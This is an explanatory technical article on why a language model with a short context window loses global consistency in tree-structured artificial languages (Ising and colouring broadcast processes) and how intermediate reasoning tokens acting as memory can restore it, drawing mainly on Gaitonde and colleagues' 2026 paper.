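# Why intermediate reasoning tokens can help a short-context autoregressive model produce globally consistent outputs

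## What is being asked, and in what artificial language can it be answered exactly?

An autoregressive language model is a program that produces text one token at a time. A token is usually a word or a piece of a word. The model uses the preceding tokens to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Nearly all chatbots and coding assistants in 2026 work this way.

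An autoregressive model with a context window of k tokens draws each new token based only on the k most recent ones. Once the output is longer than the window, the model has to continue the text without access to its beginning. The question is what goes wrong then, and why a model that writes short notes to itself along the way can avoid it.

### Windows and notes

The theory assumes that once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one, and nothing about the lost token survives except through its influence on the tokens that remain. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) shows that any autoregressive model with a window of K tokens is therefore equivalent to a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. The states are the possible contents of the window. For such a model, two texts with different openings but the same last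 K tokens have exactly the same distribution of continuations.

Commercial services do not always let the window slide like this. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a response that reaches the limit stops and comes back marked as incomplete. The sliding window is a useful idealisation because it isolates the effect of not being able to look back.

Reasoning tokens are tokens that a model writes for its own later use and that do not appear in the final output. OpenAI's current models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them per response. The user cannot read them, but they take up room in the context window like any other token, and while they are in the window they can influence what the model writes next. A model that rewrites a note before the old copy drops out of the window can therefore carry a fact forward indefinitely, however short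 the window is.

The central result below concerns the memory state, which is the content of the latest set of reasoning tokens that the model carries from one stretch of output to the next. This differs from the trace length, which is the total number of reasoning tokens over the whole output. A model that writes a 20-token note after each of 500 stretches of text has a memory state of 20 tokens and a trace length of 10,000.

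### Right in every part, wrong as a whole

Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit, and the model replies with twelve paragraphs. Each paragraph is sensible and follows from the one before, but the third leans towards yes, the sixth lists exceptions, the ninth leans towards no, and the reply never answers the question. It lacks global consistency, meaning agreement of the whole output with the real distribution of such outputs, or with rules that bind its distant parts.

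The definition has two parts because an output can fail in two ways. The wavering answer breaks no rule, and some good answers waver, so a single example can't establish a fault. The fault shows only in the frequencies, when a thousand replies from the model waver far more often than a thousand from competent lawyers. But if each function in a computer program compiles and the program as a whole does not, that one example is enough to establish the failure.

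Measuring the first kind of fault exactly requires knowing how often real answers waver, and more generally the probability of every possible text. Nobody knows that distribution for English or any other natural language. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits of Reasoning* (14 May 2026) identifies this as a core obstacle to understanding how a longer window helps and when reasoning can take its place. The researchers, Jason Gaitonde (Duke), Frederic Koehler and Joonhyung Shin (Chicago), Elchanan Mossel (MIT) and Allan Sly (Princeton), therefore invented a language whose distribution they know completely. Most of what follows relies on their paper.

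A language model's usual score, its average success at predicting the next token, is not an adequate test of global consistency, because a model with a short window can score very well on average. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade, Liang and Valiant, 2016) proves this for sequences whose past and future share a limited amount of mutual information, which is the number of bits (or nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits) that one part of a sequence reveals about another. If that amount is at most I, a model that uses only the most recent I/ε observations can keep its expected error per prediction to ε, compared with an ideal predictor that uses the entire past and the true distribution. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With I = 10 nats, a window of 1,000 observations brings the average error down to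 0.01 nats.

An average divergence of 0.01 nats per token is excellent for a single step, but these divergences add up along a sequence. Over 100,000 tokens they total 1,000 nats, so a model can predict the next token well on average and still produce whole texts whose distribution is far from that of real ones.

### A language that grows on a tree

Linguists have drawn sentences as trees since the school grammars of the nineteenth century, and the practice continued through Leonard Bloomfield's constituents and Noam Chomsky's syntax to the probabilistic grammars of computational linguistics. The artificial language extends the tree from a sentence to the whole text. A hidden topic at the top governs hidden subtopics, these govern smaller units, and only the bottom row is visible as tokens.

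The tree here is an assumed model of language, and researchers still dispute how far real language is tree-shaped. Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025) gives the abstract of an experiment in which Liu and colleagues had 372 people and several language models infer which words to delete from a sentence. Both tended to remove whole constituents, the units that correspond to branches of a grammatical tree, and the researchers could rebuild the tree from the deletions. In contrast, SciTechDaily's *Have We Been Wrong About Language for 70 Years?* (2026) reports work by Yngwie Nielsen and Morten Christiansen on strings such as "in the middle of the", which are very common but correspond to no branch. People process such a sequence of word classes faster after meeting it once, which suggests that they store it as a unit.

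Both studies concern single sentences. For whole texts, *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) divides stories into nested chunks and compares the result with a theory of random trees. With a branching factor of four, the randomness of the trees alone is about 2.5 nats per token, close to the figure estimated with language models for fiction. The match is striking, but it doesn't prove that the text came from a tree. Gaitonde and colleagues don't claim that natural language is generated this way either, and they leave the study of similar effects in it to future work.

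The exact definition is short. Take a tree in which every node has d children and which is h levels high. It has n = d^h leaves at the bottom, and these leaves, read from left to right, are the text. A broadcast process fills in the tree from the top:

1. Draw a value for the root from a starting distribution.
2. Give each child a value at random, according to a transition rule that depends only on the value of its parent. Children of the same parent draw independently of one another.
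3. Repeat level by level until the leaves have values, then show the leaves and hide everything else.

The language is the probability distribution over leaf sequences that this procedure produces. Unlike a list of permitted sentences, it assigns a probability to every possible text, and a model that predicts tokens is trained to approximate this kind of distribution. The experiments by Gaitonde and colleagues include d = 3 and h = 8, which gives 6,561 visible tokens and 3,280 hidden nodes above them.

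Probabilists studied this process long before anyone used it to study neural networks. Mossel's 2004 *Survey: Information flow on trees* describes it as a symbol that travels from the root through independent copies of a noisy channel, one for each edge. The classical problem is whether the leaves of a very tall tree still contain information about the root symbol. Machine-learning theorists have since studied several related processes. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, study one in which each hidden symbol is replaced by a group of symbols at once, so siblings can depend on each other. They prove that a deep network can efficiently learn to identify the root of such a tree from its leaves. Gaitonde and colleagues study the opposite problem of how to generate the leaves.

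### Soft tendencies: the Ising language

The paper uses two transition rules. In the Ising language, named after a model of magnetism, every node is either +1 or −1, and a fair coin toss determines the root. A child copies its parent with probability ρ, and otherwise takes its value from a new fair coin toss. Since the coin lands on the parent's value half the time, child and parent agree with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and differ with probability (1 − ρ)/2. With ρ = 0.9, they agree 95% of the time.

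A tree with d = 3 and h = 2 is small enough to sample by hand. It has a root, three hidden nodes below it, and nine leaves, three under each hidden node. Let ρ be 0.9.

- The coin for the root lands on +.
- The first hidden node copies the root and becomes +. The second does not copy, which happens one time in ten, and its own coin lands on −. The third copies and becomes +.
- The three leaves under the first hidden node all copy it: + + +. Those under the second copy too: − − −. Under the third, two leaves copy, while the last tosses a coin and gets −, so the group reads + + −.

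The text is + + + − − − + + −. A reader sees only these nine signs, not the + at the root or the three values in the middle.

The root can be thought of as the answer to the tenant's question, and the leaves as the sentences of the reply, each leaning towards yes or no. As long as ρ is below 1, any string of nine signs can occur, even one that alternates from start to finish, so no single text can be wrong. But leaves tend to agree at every distance. Two leaves with the same parent agree 90.5% of the time, and two whose paths meet only at the root agree 82.8% of the time. In the tree of height 8, the most distant leaves agree 59% of the time, which is barely better than chance for any one pair. However, two thirds of the text lies at that distance from any given leaf, so these many slight tendencies have a large joint effect.

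The natural summary of a text is the sum of its leaves, which is far from zero when a large majority of the leaves have the same sign and close to zero when the signs are nearly evenly split. In very tall trees, the sum stays correlated with the root if dρ² is above the Kesten–Stigum threshold of 1.

### Hard rules: the colouring language

The second language has q colours instead of two signs. The root takes any colour with equal probability, and each child takes any of the q − 1 colours that differ from its parent's with equal probability.

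Now some texts are impossible. With three colours and three children per node, a parent whose children are red, blue and green has no colour left for itself. Such a conflict is visible at once, within three tokens, but others are not. Consider a tree of height 2 with these nine leaves:

| Group of leaves | Colour that the group forces on its hidden parent |
|---|---|
| red, blue, red | green |
| blue, green, blue | red |
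| red, green, green | blue |

Each group is legal on its own, and any two are legal together. For example, the first and second groups have parents coloured green and red, which leaves blue for the root. All three together are impossible because the root would have to differ from green, red and blue. Checking one group or two neighbouring groups therefore cannot reveal the error.

Gaitonde and colleagues offer this language as a simple model of code and formal mathematics, where one contradiction between distant parts makes the whole invalid. The example depends on each group determining its parent's colour. When the leaves of a whole subtree determine the colour of its root, this is called freezing, and it is typical of trees with many children per node and few colours.

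### The best possible model with a short window

With the language fixed, the model still has to be specified. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, is hard to analyse directly after training, so Gaitonde and colleagues replace it with the best possible predictor that has access to only the last k tokens. They call this substitution the k-gram ansatz. An ansatz is a working assumption justified by its results, in this case that a trained transformer with window k behaves like the ideal predictor with the same window. Whether real transformers do so has to be tested by experiment.

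Predictors based on the last k tokens go back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. In general they are infeasible to compute for large k, because a table of predictions needs a row for every possible window. With only two symbols and a window of 64 tokens, the table has more than 10^19 rows. The tree makes the calculation manageable because all the information the past carries about the future passes through the hidden nodes above the current position.

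The same fact connects the tree with the theorem on short memory. In the Ising language, each position has at most h hidden values above it, so the past and the future share at most h bits of information, or eight bits for a text of 6,561 tokens. A short-window model that is given its position in the tree should therefore predict single tokens well, even though problems will appear in the whole texts it generates in this language.

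To simplify the proofs, the theory uses an idealised generator that writes one block at a time. A block is the set of leaves of one subtree of height w, so it has d^w tokens. The context depth w is the height of the largest subtree whose leaves fit in the window.

1. It draws the first block from the true distribution of a single block.
2. For each later block, it draws at random how far up the tree the new block and the previous one have their lowest common ancestor. The probabilities are the true frequencies among neighbouring blocks.
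3. It draws the new block from the exact conditional distribution given the previous block and that distance. It uses no earlier block.

The second step is needed because a block does not show its place in the tree. In the tree with d = 3 and h = 8, blocks of nine leaves make 729 blocks and 728 neighbouring pairs. In 486 of these pairs, the hidden roots of the two blocks share a parent. The common ancestor lies two levels above those roots for 162 pairs and three levels above for 54, and two pairs are related only through the root of the whole tree. The generator averages over these cases. A model trained on randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring blocks, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, would match this generator exactly.

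Real models generate text one token at a time. So do the transformers in the paper's experiments, which also receive punctuation tokens that mark where subtrees end. Gaitonde and colleagues expect that a longer proof would extend their theorems to token-by-token generation, but they do not give one.

In the nine-leaf text from above, let the window hold one block of three leaves, and suppose that the first two blocks are + + + and − − −. In the true language, the first block is evidence for a positive root and the second is equally strong evidence for a negative one, so the hidden parent of the third block is + or − with probability one half each. The generator's window contains only − − −, so it infers a negative parent for the second block and makes the third parent negative with a probability of about 90%. If the first two blocks are both + + +, the generator's estimate is too low instead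 of too high. The true probability of a positive third parent is about 95%, but the generator has half the evidence and again arrives at about 90%.

Yet no test on neighbouring blocks would expose this error, because the first and second blocks have exactly the same joint distribution as in the language, and so do the second and third. Only the first and third blocks have the wrong joint distribution. Their hidden parents agree in 90.5% of true texts but in about 82% of generated ones. This gap is modest with three blocks, and it widens as more blocks separate the two being compared.

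The generator already makes the best use of everything in its window, and the information that would have corrected it lies outside, so better training or a larger network would not help. Gaitonde and colleagues sometimes write as if they had ruled out every model with a short window, but their theorems concern only this generator, the ideal product of training on prediction. Other short-window programs can be perfectly consistent. A program that always printed + would need no window at all. In the colouring language, a program that made every leaf red would never break a rule, since each level of hidden nodes can take a colour different from the next. But these programs are useless for sampling the language, because they always write the same text. The difficulty is to reproduce the language's variety while keeping its long-range agreement.

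### The two claims

The paper's first claim is that without reasoning tokens, the window must hold Ω(n) tokens, meaning at least some fixed fraction of the text's length n. With a shorter window, the sums in the Ising language (above the Kesten–Stigum threshold) cluster too closely around zero, and the shortfall in their spread grows with the height of the tree. In the colouring language, when each node has enough children for freezing, a generator whose window covers less than the whole tree produces an impossible text with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of colours increases.

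The second claim is that a model can sample exactly from the true language if it can read and rewrite a memory state of about log n bits between blocks, even when each block is a single leaf. The claim holds for every transition rule, so it covers both languages and any other broadcast process with a finite set of values.

Adding a level to the tree shows the difference between n and log n. With three children per node, increasing the height from 8 to 9 lengthens the text from 6,561 tokens to 19,683. A model without notes then needs about three times the window, while a model with notes has to store one more hidden value and one more digit of its position, which together take less than three bits for the Ising language.

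## Why does a model with a short window lose the overall direction of what it writes?

An Ising text has an overall direction when a clear majority of its signs agree. The farther the sum of the signs at its leaves is from zero, the stronger the direction. In a text of 6,561 signs, the sum can lie anywhere between −6,561 and +6,561. If the signs were independent coin tosses, the sum would typically be about 81 from zero, the square root of the length. In the true language with d = 3, h = 8 and ρ = 0.9, the typical distance is about 3,000. The root is as often − as + in the true language, so the sum averages zero there too, and only its spread shows whether the texts tend to have a direction.

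### Where the spread comes from

The variance of the sum is the average of its square. Squaring the sum produces a product for every pair of leaves, and the average of each product is the pair's correlation, which is 1 if the two leaves always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. The variance is therefore the sum of these correlations over all pairs, near and far. Dividing it by the number of leaves gives the normalised variance, which is 1 for coin tosses.

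Two leaves whose lowest common ancestor lies k levels up have a correlation of ρ^(2k), because the ancestor's value has to survive k copying steps on the way to each of them. The rest is counting. Gaitonde and colleagues give the general formula, and for the worked example it yields the following contributions, seen from any one leaf:

| Levels up to the common ancestor | Number of leaves | Correlation with the given leaf | Contribution to the normalised variance |
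|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.66 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.53 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 54 | 0.43 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 162 | 0.35 | 56.5 |
| 6 | 486 | 0.28 | 137.3 |
| 7 | 1,458 | 0.23 | 333.5 |
| 8 | 4,374 | 0.19 | 810.5 |

Adding 1 for the leaf itself brings the total to about 1,377. The most distant leaves have the weakest correlation, 0.9^16 ≈ 0.19, but there are so many of them that they supply 59% of the total. The 81 leaves of the subtree four levels high supply less than 3%. A model whose window holds 81 leaves can get that 3% exactly right and still miss the other 97%.

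### The Kesten–Stigum threshold

Each contribution in the table is 2.43 times the one above it, because one more level multiplies the number of leaves by d = 3 and their correlation by ρ² = 0.81. If dρ² is above 1, distant leaves dominate and the normalised variance grows exponentially with the height of the tree. If it is below 1, the contributions shrink with each level and the total stays bounded. The boundary dρ² = 1 is called the Kesten–Stigum threshold, after Harry Kesten and Bernt Stigum, who studied it in 1966 for branching populations.

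The threshold also determines whether the root can be inferred from the sum. If the root is +, the sum averages (dρ)^h, which is 2.7^8 or about 2,824 in the example, with a spread of about 1,029. The sums for the two possible roots therefore form two well-separated clusters. With ρ = 0.5, dρ² is only 0.75, and the clusters overlap heavily because a positive root shifts the average by only 26 while the spread is about 133. For d = 3, the threshold is ρ ≈ 0.577, where a child agrees with its parent 79% of the time.

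Mossel's *Survey* gives a short proof that the separation lasts in trees of any height. Above the threshold, the gap between the two averages and the typical size of the sum both grow as (dρ)^h, so the gap remains a fixed share of the typical size and the two distributions cannot become indistinguishable. Below the threshold, noise from the many copying steps grows faster than the signal. Mossel and Yuval Peres proved in *Information flow on trees* (2003) that the number of leaves of each kind then gives no information about the root in the limit, for any transition rule. In the Ising language, no method of reading the leaves, even one that uses their order, recovers the root of a very tall tree at or below the threshold.

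For the Ising language, the sum of the leaves has the same threshold for identifying the root as the best possible method. Some more elaborate methods do worse. For example, taking a majority vote within each group of three siblings, then among the results, and so on up to the root, works only if ρ is above 2/3. Garnier-Brun, Kulka and Lucibello (2026) found in *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* that, on the binary tree, the sign of the sum identifies the root almost as accurately as the optimal method.

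### How the signal fades from block to block

With a context depth of w = 4, the idealised generator writes the text in 81 blocks of 81 leaves, and each new block depends only on the one before. Each block has its own hidden root, and the text keeps its direction to the extent that these 81 roots agree.

Two things weaken the agreement. The first is the ordinary noise of the tree. If the roots of two neighbouring blocks have their common ancestor s levels above them, their correlation is ρ^(2s). Neighbours share a parent unless the left one is the last of its siblings, which happens one time in three; then the same question arises one level higher. In a tall tree, the meeting height is therefore s with probability (1 − 1/d)·d^−(s−1), or 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on. The average correlation between neighbouring block roots is

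α = (1 − 1/d)ρ² + (1 − 1/d)ρ⁴/d + … = (d − 1)ρ² / (d − ρ²),

which is 0.740 for the example. In a tree with only four levels above the blocks, the exact count gives 0.745. (The appendix of the May 2026 paper states this distribution with 1/d in place of 1 − 1/d, which would make α 0.59. The proof printed below the statement gives 1 − 1/d. The theorems hold either way, since they need only an α below 1.)

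The agreement weakens further because the generator can't see the previous block's root and has to infer it from the leaves. Let m be its best estimate, on a scale from −1 for certainly negative to +1 for certainly positive. For a small block with leaves + + −, m is 0.9, so the root is + with probability 95%. The generator then continues as if it had drawn a root at random with those odds. The real root and the drawn one are each + with probability 95%, independently, so the expected product of their signs is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or m². The average of m² over all blocks that can occur is q, which is about 0.97 for blocks of three leaves and about 0.96 for blocks of 81. Above the Kesten–Stigum threshold, q stays above a positive limit however large the blocks are.

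From each block to the next, then, the signal passes through a guess (factor q) and a step across the tree (factor α). For two blocks that are j places apart, the correlation of their roots is

α · (αq)^(j−1).

The formula has one fewer factor of q than α because neighbouring blocks have exactly the right joint distribution, so guessing adds no error at the first step. With blocks of three leaves, the formula gives the 82% agreement from the earlier three-block example.

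In the example with 81-leaf blocks, αq is about 0.72. The roots of the first and fourth blocks have a correlation of 0.66 in the true language and 0.38 in the generated one. The correlations are 0.53 and 0.05 for the first and tenth blocks, and 0.43 and 0.0001 for the first and twenty-eighth. In the true language, the correlation then stops falling. The first and last blocks also have a correlation of 0.43 because, like the first and twenty-eighth, they meet at the root of the whole text, four levels up. In the generated language, the first block can influence the twenty-eighth only through the 26 blocks between them.

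A better estimate of the previous block's root would hardly help. Even if the generator could read that root exactly, making q equal to 1, the correlation would still shrink by the factor α at every step. The generator lacks the values further up the tree, the grandparents and great-grandparents that the next block shares with blocks far outside the window. The previous block's root is only a noisy copy of those values.

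The correlation would still be too low if the generator did not choose s at random. Suppose it knew its exact position in the tree, as a model can when punctuation marks the ends of subtrees. Between the first and fourth blocks it would cross two boundaries with s = 1 and one with s = 2, so the correlation would be 0.81 × 0.81 × 0.66 × q², or about 0.40. That is only slightly above the 0.38 of the generator that draws s at random, and far below the true 0.66.

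### From fading correlation to a small sum

The variance of the generated sum follows by adding up the blocks. Given its root, a block of d^w leaves has an average sum of (dρ)^w in the root's direction, which is 53.1 for 81 leaves. The sums of two blocks j places apart therefore have an average product of

(dρ)^(2w) · α · (αq)^(j−1).

These products shrink geometrically as j grows, so their sum per block stays bounded however many blocks follow. Each block contributes its own variance plus about 2(dρ)^(2w) · α/(1 − αq) from its pairings with later blocks. The factor of 2 appears because each pair counts twice.

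In the example, a block's own variance is about 3,190, and its partners add about 14,260 after a small correction for the ends of the text. Multiplying the sum by 81 blocks and dividing by the number of leaves, 6,561, gives a normalised variance of about 215, which is between a seventh and a sixth of the true language's 1,377. Even with perfect knowledge of each previous block's root, the figure would rise only to about 233.

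Gaitonde and colleagues state the general result as their Theorem 3.1. Above the Kesten–Stigum threshold, as w and h − w both grow, the logarithms of the normalised variances are

- for the generator: w · log(dρ²) + log A
- for the true language: h · log(dρ²) + log C

up to errors that vanish in the limit. The constants do not depend on the height or the window. C is (1 − 1/d) · dρ²/(dρ² − 1), or 1.13 in the example, and A is C + 2α/(1 − αq), or about 6.3. The difference that matters is between w and h. In the true language every additional level of the tree multiplies the normalised variance by dρ². For the generator only levels inside the window do so, and a longer text merely adds more blocks.

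The generator's share of the true variance is therefore about (A/C) / (dρ²)^(h−w), which falls by a factor of 2.43 for each level that the window misses. When only a few levels are missing, the exact sum is more reliable than this approximation:

| Leaves in the window | Share of the text | Normalised variance | Share of the true variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,561 | all | 1,377 | 100% |
| 2,187 | 1/3 | 1,318 | 96% |
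| 729 | 1/9 | 972 | 71% |
| 243 | 1/27 | 498 | 36% |
| 81 | 1/81 | 215 | 16% |
| 27 | 1/243 | 90 | 7% |

The last column depends almost entirely on the number of missing levels and hardly on the length of the text. To keep at least half of the true variance, the generator needs a window between 1/27 and 1/9 of the text, whether the text has 6,561 tokens or 43 million. This is why the theorem requires w to be within a constant of h. The window holds d^w leaves and the text holds d^h, so a fixed number of missing levels means the window covers a fixed fraction of the text.

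If the window grows more slowly than the text, the gap between them grows without limit. For example, a tree of height 16 has about 43 million leaves, and a window equal to the square root of that number is 6,561. This window could hold all of the shorter text, but here it covers only half the levels, and the variance of the sum falls to about 1/219 of its true value.

All this depends on ρ being above the threshold. With ρ = 0.5, the language has hardly any overall direction to lose. The true normalised variance is only 2.8 at height 8, and a window of 81 leaves reproduces about 89% of it. That share stays above 80% however tall the tree grows.

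### Two peaks become one

The variance shows that generated sums are too small but does not describe the shape of their distribution. To measure the shape, Gaitonde and colleagues use the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the sum divided by the square of its variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and the excess kurtosis is the kurtosis minus 3. The lowest possible excess kurtosis is −2, which occurs when a quantity has only two equally likely values, such as +1 and −1.

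The true language comes close to that extreme. Its excess kurtosis in the example is about −1.72, because the sums form two clusters, one for each value of the root, with few texts in between. A text usually falls in between when the root's three children don't all have the same value. This happens in 14% of texts, where one child differs from the other two and its third of the text brings the sum closer to zero. In the other 86%, all three thirds move the sum in the same direction.

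Garnier-Brun and colleagues worked out the same effect exactly for two children per node. If just one of the two edges below the root flips the sign, the halves of the text carry opposite signals, and the sign of the sum matches the root's only half the time. A bell curve around the average for a positive root therefore underestimates how often the sum has the wrong sign, and does so exponentially at low noise. The distribution around each root's average becomes a bell curve only as the noise approaches the Kesten–Stigum threshold.

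In the generated language the two heaps merge into one. Above the threshold, the excess kurtosis of the generated sum tends to 0 as w and h − w grow (Theorem 3.2), because the sum of many nearly independent quantities approaches a bell curve by the central limit theorem. With αq at 0.72, the correlation between block roots halves about every two blocks. A text of 81 blocks therefore consists of many stretches that lean one way or the other, each nearly independent of what came long before it. For w = 4 and h = 8, the formulas in the proof give an excess kurtosis of about −0.2, which is close to the limit.

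The two shapes make different texts typical. About 3% of true texts are almost evenly split, with between 46% and 54% plus signs, compared with about a third of generated texts. These evenly split texts correspond to the tenant's twelve paragraphs that never settle on yes or no. A model can produce them this often and still have an excellent average score at predicting the next token. Trained transformers reproduce both the variance and the kurtosis that the theory predicts.

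### Exponential and power-law decay

Lin and Tegmark (2017), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, had found the same contrast between windows and trees in a more general form. They studied how much information one symbol carries about another as the distance between them grows, and proved opposite results for two kinds of generator.

In a Markov chain, where each symbol depends only on the previous one, the information two symbols share falls exponentially with the distance between them. Each step multiplies the remaining dependence by a factor below 1, the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix. A model with a fixed window is also a Markov chain, with the contents of the window as its state, so the information two windows share falls exponentially too. Two tokens cannot share more information than the windows that contain them, so a longer window doesn't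 prevent the exponential decay.

In a tree grammar, the dependence also shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, but the steps run along the branches of the tree. Two leaves that are τ tokens apart typically have a common ancestor about log_d τ levels up, so the path between them has only about 2 log_d τ edges. Because an exponential of a logarithm is a power, the information falls as a negative power of τ, which is much slower than exponential decay in τ.

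In the worked example, the correlation between leaves in the true language falls roughly as τ^(−0.19), so doubling the distance reduces it by about an eighth. In the generated language, it halves about every 170 tokens. The exponent also explains the threshold at dρ² = 1. Correlations that fall as τ^(−a) have a sum that grows without limit if a is below 1 and stays finite if a is above 1. For the Ising language, a is below 1 exactly when dρ² is above 1. With a fixed window, the generated language's correlations fall exponentially, so their sum is finite even when dρ² is above 1.

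Lin and Tegmark's theorem is broader than Theorem 3.1 because it covers every generator with a fixed window, but it says less about how fast dependence decays. The rate depends on the second-largest eigenvalue, which can be arbitrarily close to 1, and a slow exponential can look like a power law over any finite length. An exception to the decay is a program that picks a sign at random and repeats it forever. It needs a window of only one token, yet the dependence between its tokens never decays. Lin and Tegmark argue that long windows are impractical because they require an impossibly large table of probabilities, but a transformer doesn't need to store that table. Gaitonde and colleagues work out the actual rate for the one generator that matters here, the one that training on prediction would ideally produce.

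Writing one token at a time does not by itself destroy a text's long-range structure, provided each token is chosen using all the tokens before it. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, generated texts of 1,024 tokens from a related tree grammar, computing each token's exact probability from all the earlier tokens. The information shared between tokens fell as a power law with distance, even when they changed the sampling temperature, which controls how predictable a model's choices are.

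### Slow decay in real text

Lin and Tegmark also measured the information between characters in Wikipedia, a French corpus and articles from the magazine Slate, and found roughly a power law in each. They trained an LSTM, a type of network that carries an internal state from one character to the next, on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. The text it generated also roughly followed a power law, but had significantly less information between distant characters than Wikipedia. A Markov model that chose the next two characters from the previous two captured less than a fifth as much information as the LSTM at distances of five characters or more, despite having about a thousand times as many parameters.

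The early measurements are open to doubt because some of the long-range information in those corpora came from poems and Wikipedia's formatting code, but later work on cleaner material supports the same conclusion. Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov (2023), in *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models*, compared the two laws on seven long books in several languages. For the English *Don Quixote*, a power law missed the measured similarity between words by 20% on average, while an exponential missed it by 44% or 66%, depending on how they represented the words. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that in C4, a large collection of web pages, the information between characters falls with an exponent of about 0.12, even more slowly than in the Ising example, where the exponent is 0.38. The pattern is less clear in Wikipedia text, which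 shows signs of a steeper fall beyond about 1,000 characters.

None of these measurements shows that a tree produced the text, since a slow drift in vocabulary can also make distant passages resemble each other. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) used large language models to estimate how much a passage helps predict the next passage of equal length, and found that the amount grew as a power of the length. A Markov chain with a fixed window can't sustain such growth indefinitely, and neither can an Ising tree, in which past and future share at most one bit per level. Real text may therefore require more memory from a model than the Ising language does.

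## Why does a short window break rules that bind the whole output?

A short window only weakens a tendency in the Ising language, but in the colouring language, where a child never takes its parent's colour, it leads to texts that no valid colouring of the tree could produce. This happens because the leaves of a block often reveal the colour of its hidden root with certainty, and the generator chooses these root colours without access to most of the earlier ones.

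### When the leaves fix the root

A subtree is frozen if its leaves fix the colour of its root. A reader can check this by working upwards from the leaves. If the children of a node have q − 1 different colours between them, the node must have the remaining one. If they have fewer, its colour is undetermined and can't be used to fix the colour of its parent. *On the freezing of variables in random constraint satisfaction problems* (Semerjian, 2007) describes this procedure as a naive way to infer the root. It never gives a wrong colour, but it ignores every case where one colour is only more probable than the others.

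A node is therefore frozen if each of the other q − 1 colours appears on at least one frozen child. This is more likely when nodes have many children, because each colour then appears several times and only one of those children needs to be frozen. When nodes have few children, some colour is usually missing or appears only on children that are not frozen, and these gaps get worse from level to level.

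Sly (2008), in *Reconstruction of Random Colourings*, proved that when q is large and d is above q(log q + log log q + β), for any constant β above 1, the leaves fix the root with probability at least 1 − 1/log q, however tall the tree (log is the natural logarithm). The proof goes up one level at a time. Let p be the chance that a child is frozen. Each colour other than the parent's appears on about D = log q + log log q + β children, so the chance that none of these is frozen is about e^(−pD). If p is 1 − 1/log q, the chances for all q − 1 colours add up to about e^(1−β)/log q, which is less than 1/log q. The parent is then frozen at least as often as its children, and the same argument applies to the next level.

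Freezing depends on where the colours appear in the text, so here, unlike in the Ising language, counting the leaves of each colour is a poor substitute for knowing their order. The counts reveal the root of a very tall tree only if d is above (q − 1)², the Kesten–Stigum threshold for this rule. With 100 colours, that threshold is 9,801 children per node, while Sly's formula gives about 713. Between these two numbers, the counts carry almost no information about the root, but the arrangement of the same leaves usually determines it.

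### How the generator runs out of colours

Gaitonde and colleagues use freezing to prove that the idealised generator almost always produces an impossible text when q is large and the window covers less than the whole tree (Theorem 3.3). The theorem requires d to exceed q(log q + log log q + 1) plus a term that vanishes as q grows. The proof needs only one hidden node, v, whose d children are the roots of d consecutive blocks.

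1. Each block taken alone is a perfect sample of the language, so its leaves fix the colour of its root with a probability of at least 1 − 1/log q.
2. The generator draws the next root using only the previous block. Suppose that block fixes its root as red. The shared parent can then have any of the other q − 1 colours, and the new root can have any colour except the parent's. The new root is red with probability 1/(q − 1), and each other colour has probability (q − 2)/(q − 1)². No colour is ever ruled out.
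3. Over d blocks, every colour has many chances to appear on a frozen root. Once all q colours have appeared, v has no colour left.

The true language differs at the second step because v has a single colour, which none of its children can share. The generator in effect draws a new parent colour for each pair of neighbouring roots. With three colours, it might follow a red root with a blue one, which is legal if the parent is green. The next draw depends only on the blue root, so the parent can now be red and the third root green. The three roots then leave no colour for v, the same conflict as in the earlier nine-leaf example.

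(The paper proves the probabilities in the second step for blocks that share a parent, while the generator sometimes assumes a common ancestor further up. That only brings every colour closer to probability 1/q, so the lower bound still holds.)

The third step is the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a person must buy to complete a set of q pictures. The answer is roughly q log q. In the proof, a packet counts only if the block is frozen. The chance that a given colour never appears on a frozen root is at most

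(1 − (1 − 1/log q) · (q − 2)/(q − 1)²)^d,

and q times this number bounds the chance that any colour is missing. For large q the product is close to q · exp(−(d/q)(1 − 1/log q)). At the threshold value of d, this comes to about 1/log q, which is therefore the bound on the chance that v still has a legal colour. The 1 in the condition on d compensates for the blocks that are not frozen. (The paper's appendix quotes Sly's lemma without this 1. In that form it would contradict another of Sly's results, that for large q the leaves of a very tall tree carry no information about the root if d is below about q(log q + log log q + 0.31). Theorem 3.3 itself includes the 1.)

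The same calculation explains why freezing and failure need about the same number of children. The children in a true text freeze v if they have q − 1 different colours among them, and the children in a generated text leave no possible colour for v if they have all q. Getting all q takes hardly more children when q is large.

### A slow bound for a single node

The quantity 1/log q shrinks very slowly, falling below 5% only when there are more than about 480 million colours. For 1,000 colours and 9,841 children per node, which is just at the threshold, the full expression still allows a 22% chance that v has a legal colour.

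But this bound covers one node, and there is just one such node only when the window misses a single level of the tree. If the window misses two levels, there are d nodes directly above the blocks, and the text is impossible if any of them has no colour left. These failures are independent, because the chance that a group of siblings uses up all the colours doesn't depend on the colour of its first member. In the example with 1,000 colours, all 9,841 nodes would need to have a colour left, and the chance of this is at most 22% for each. The weak bound therefore matters only for the largest incomplete window, which holds 1/d of the text.

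### Three colours and four children

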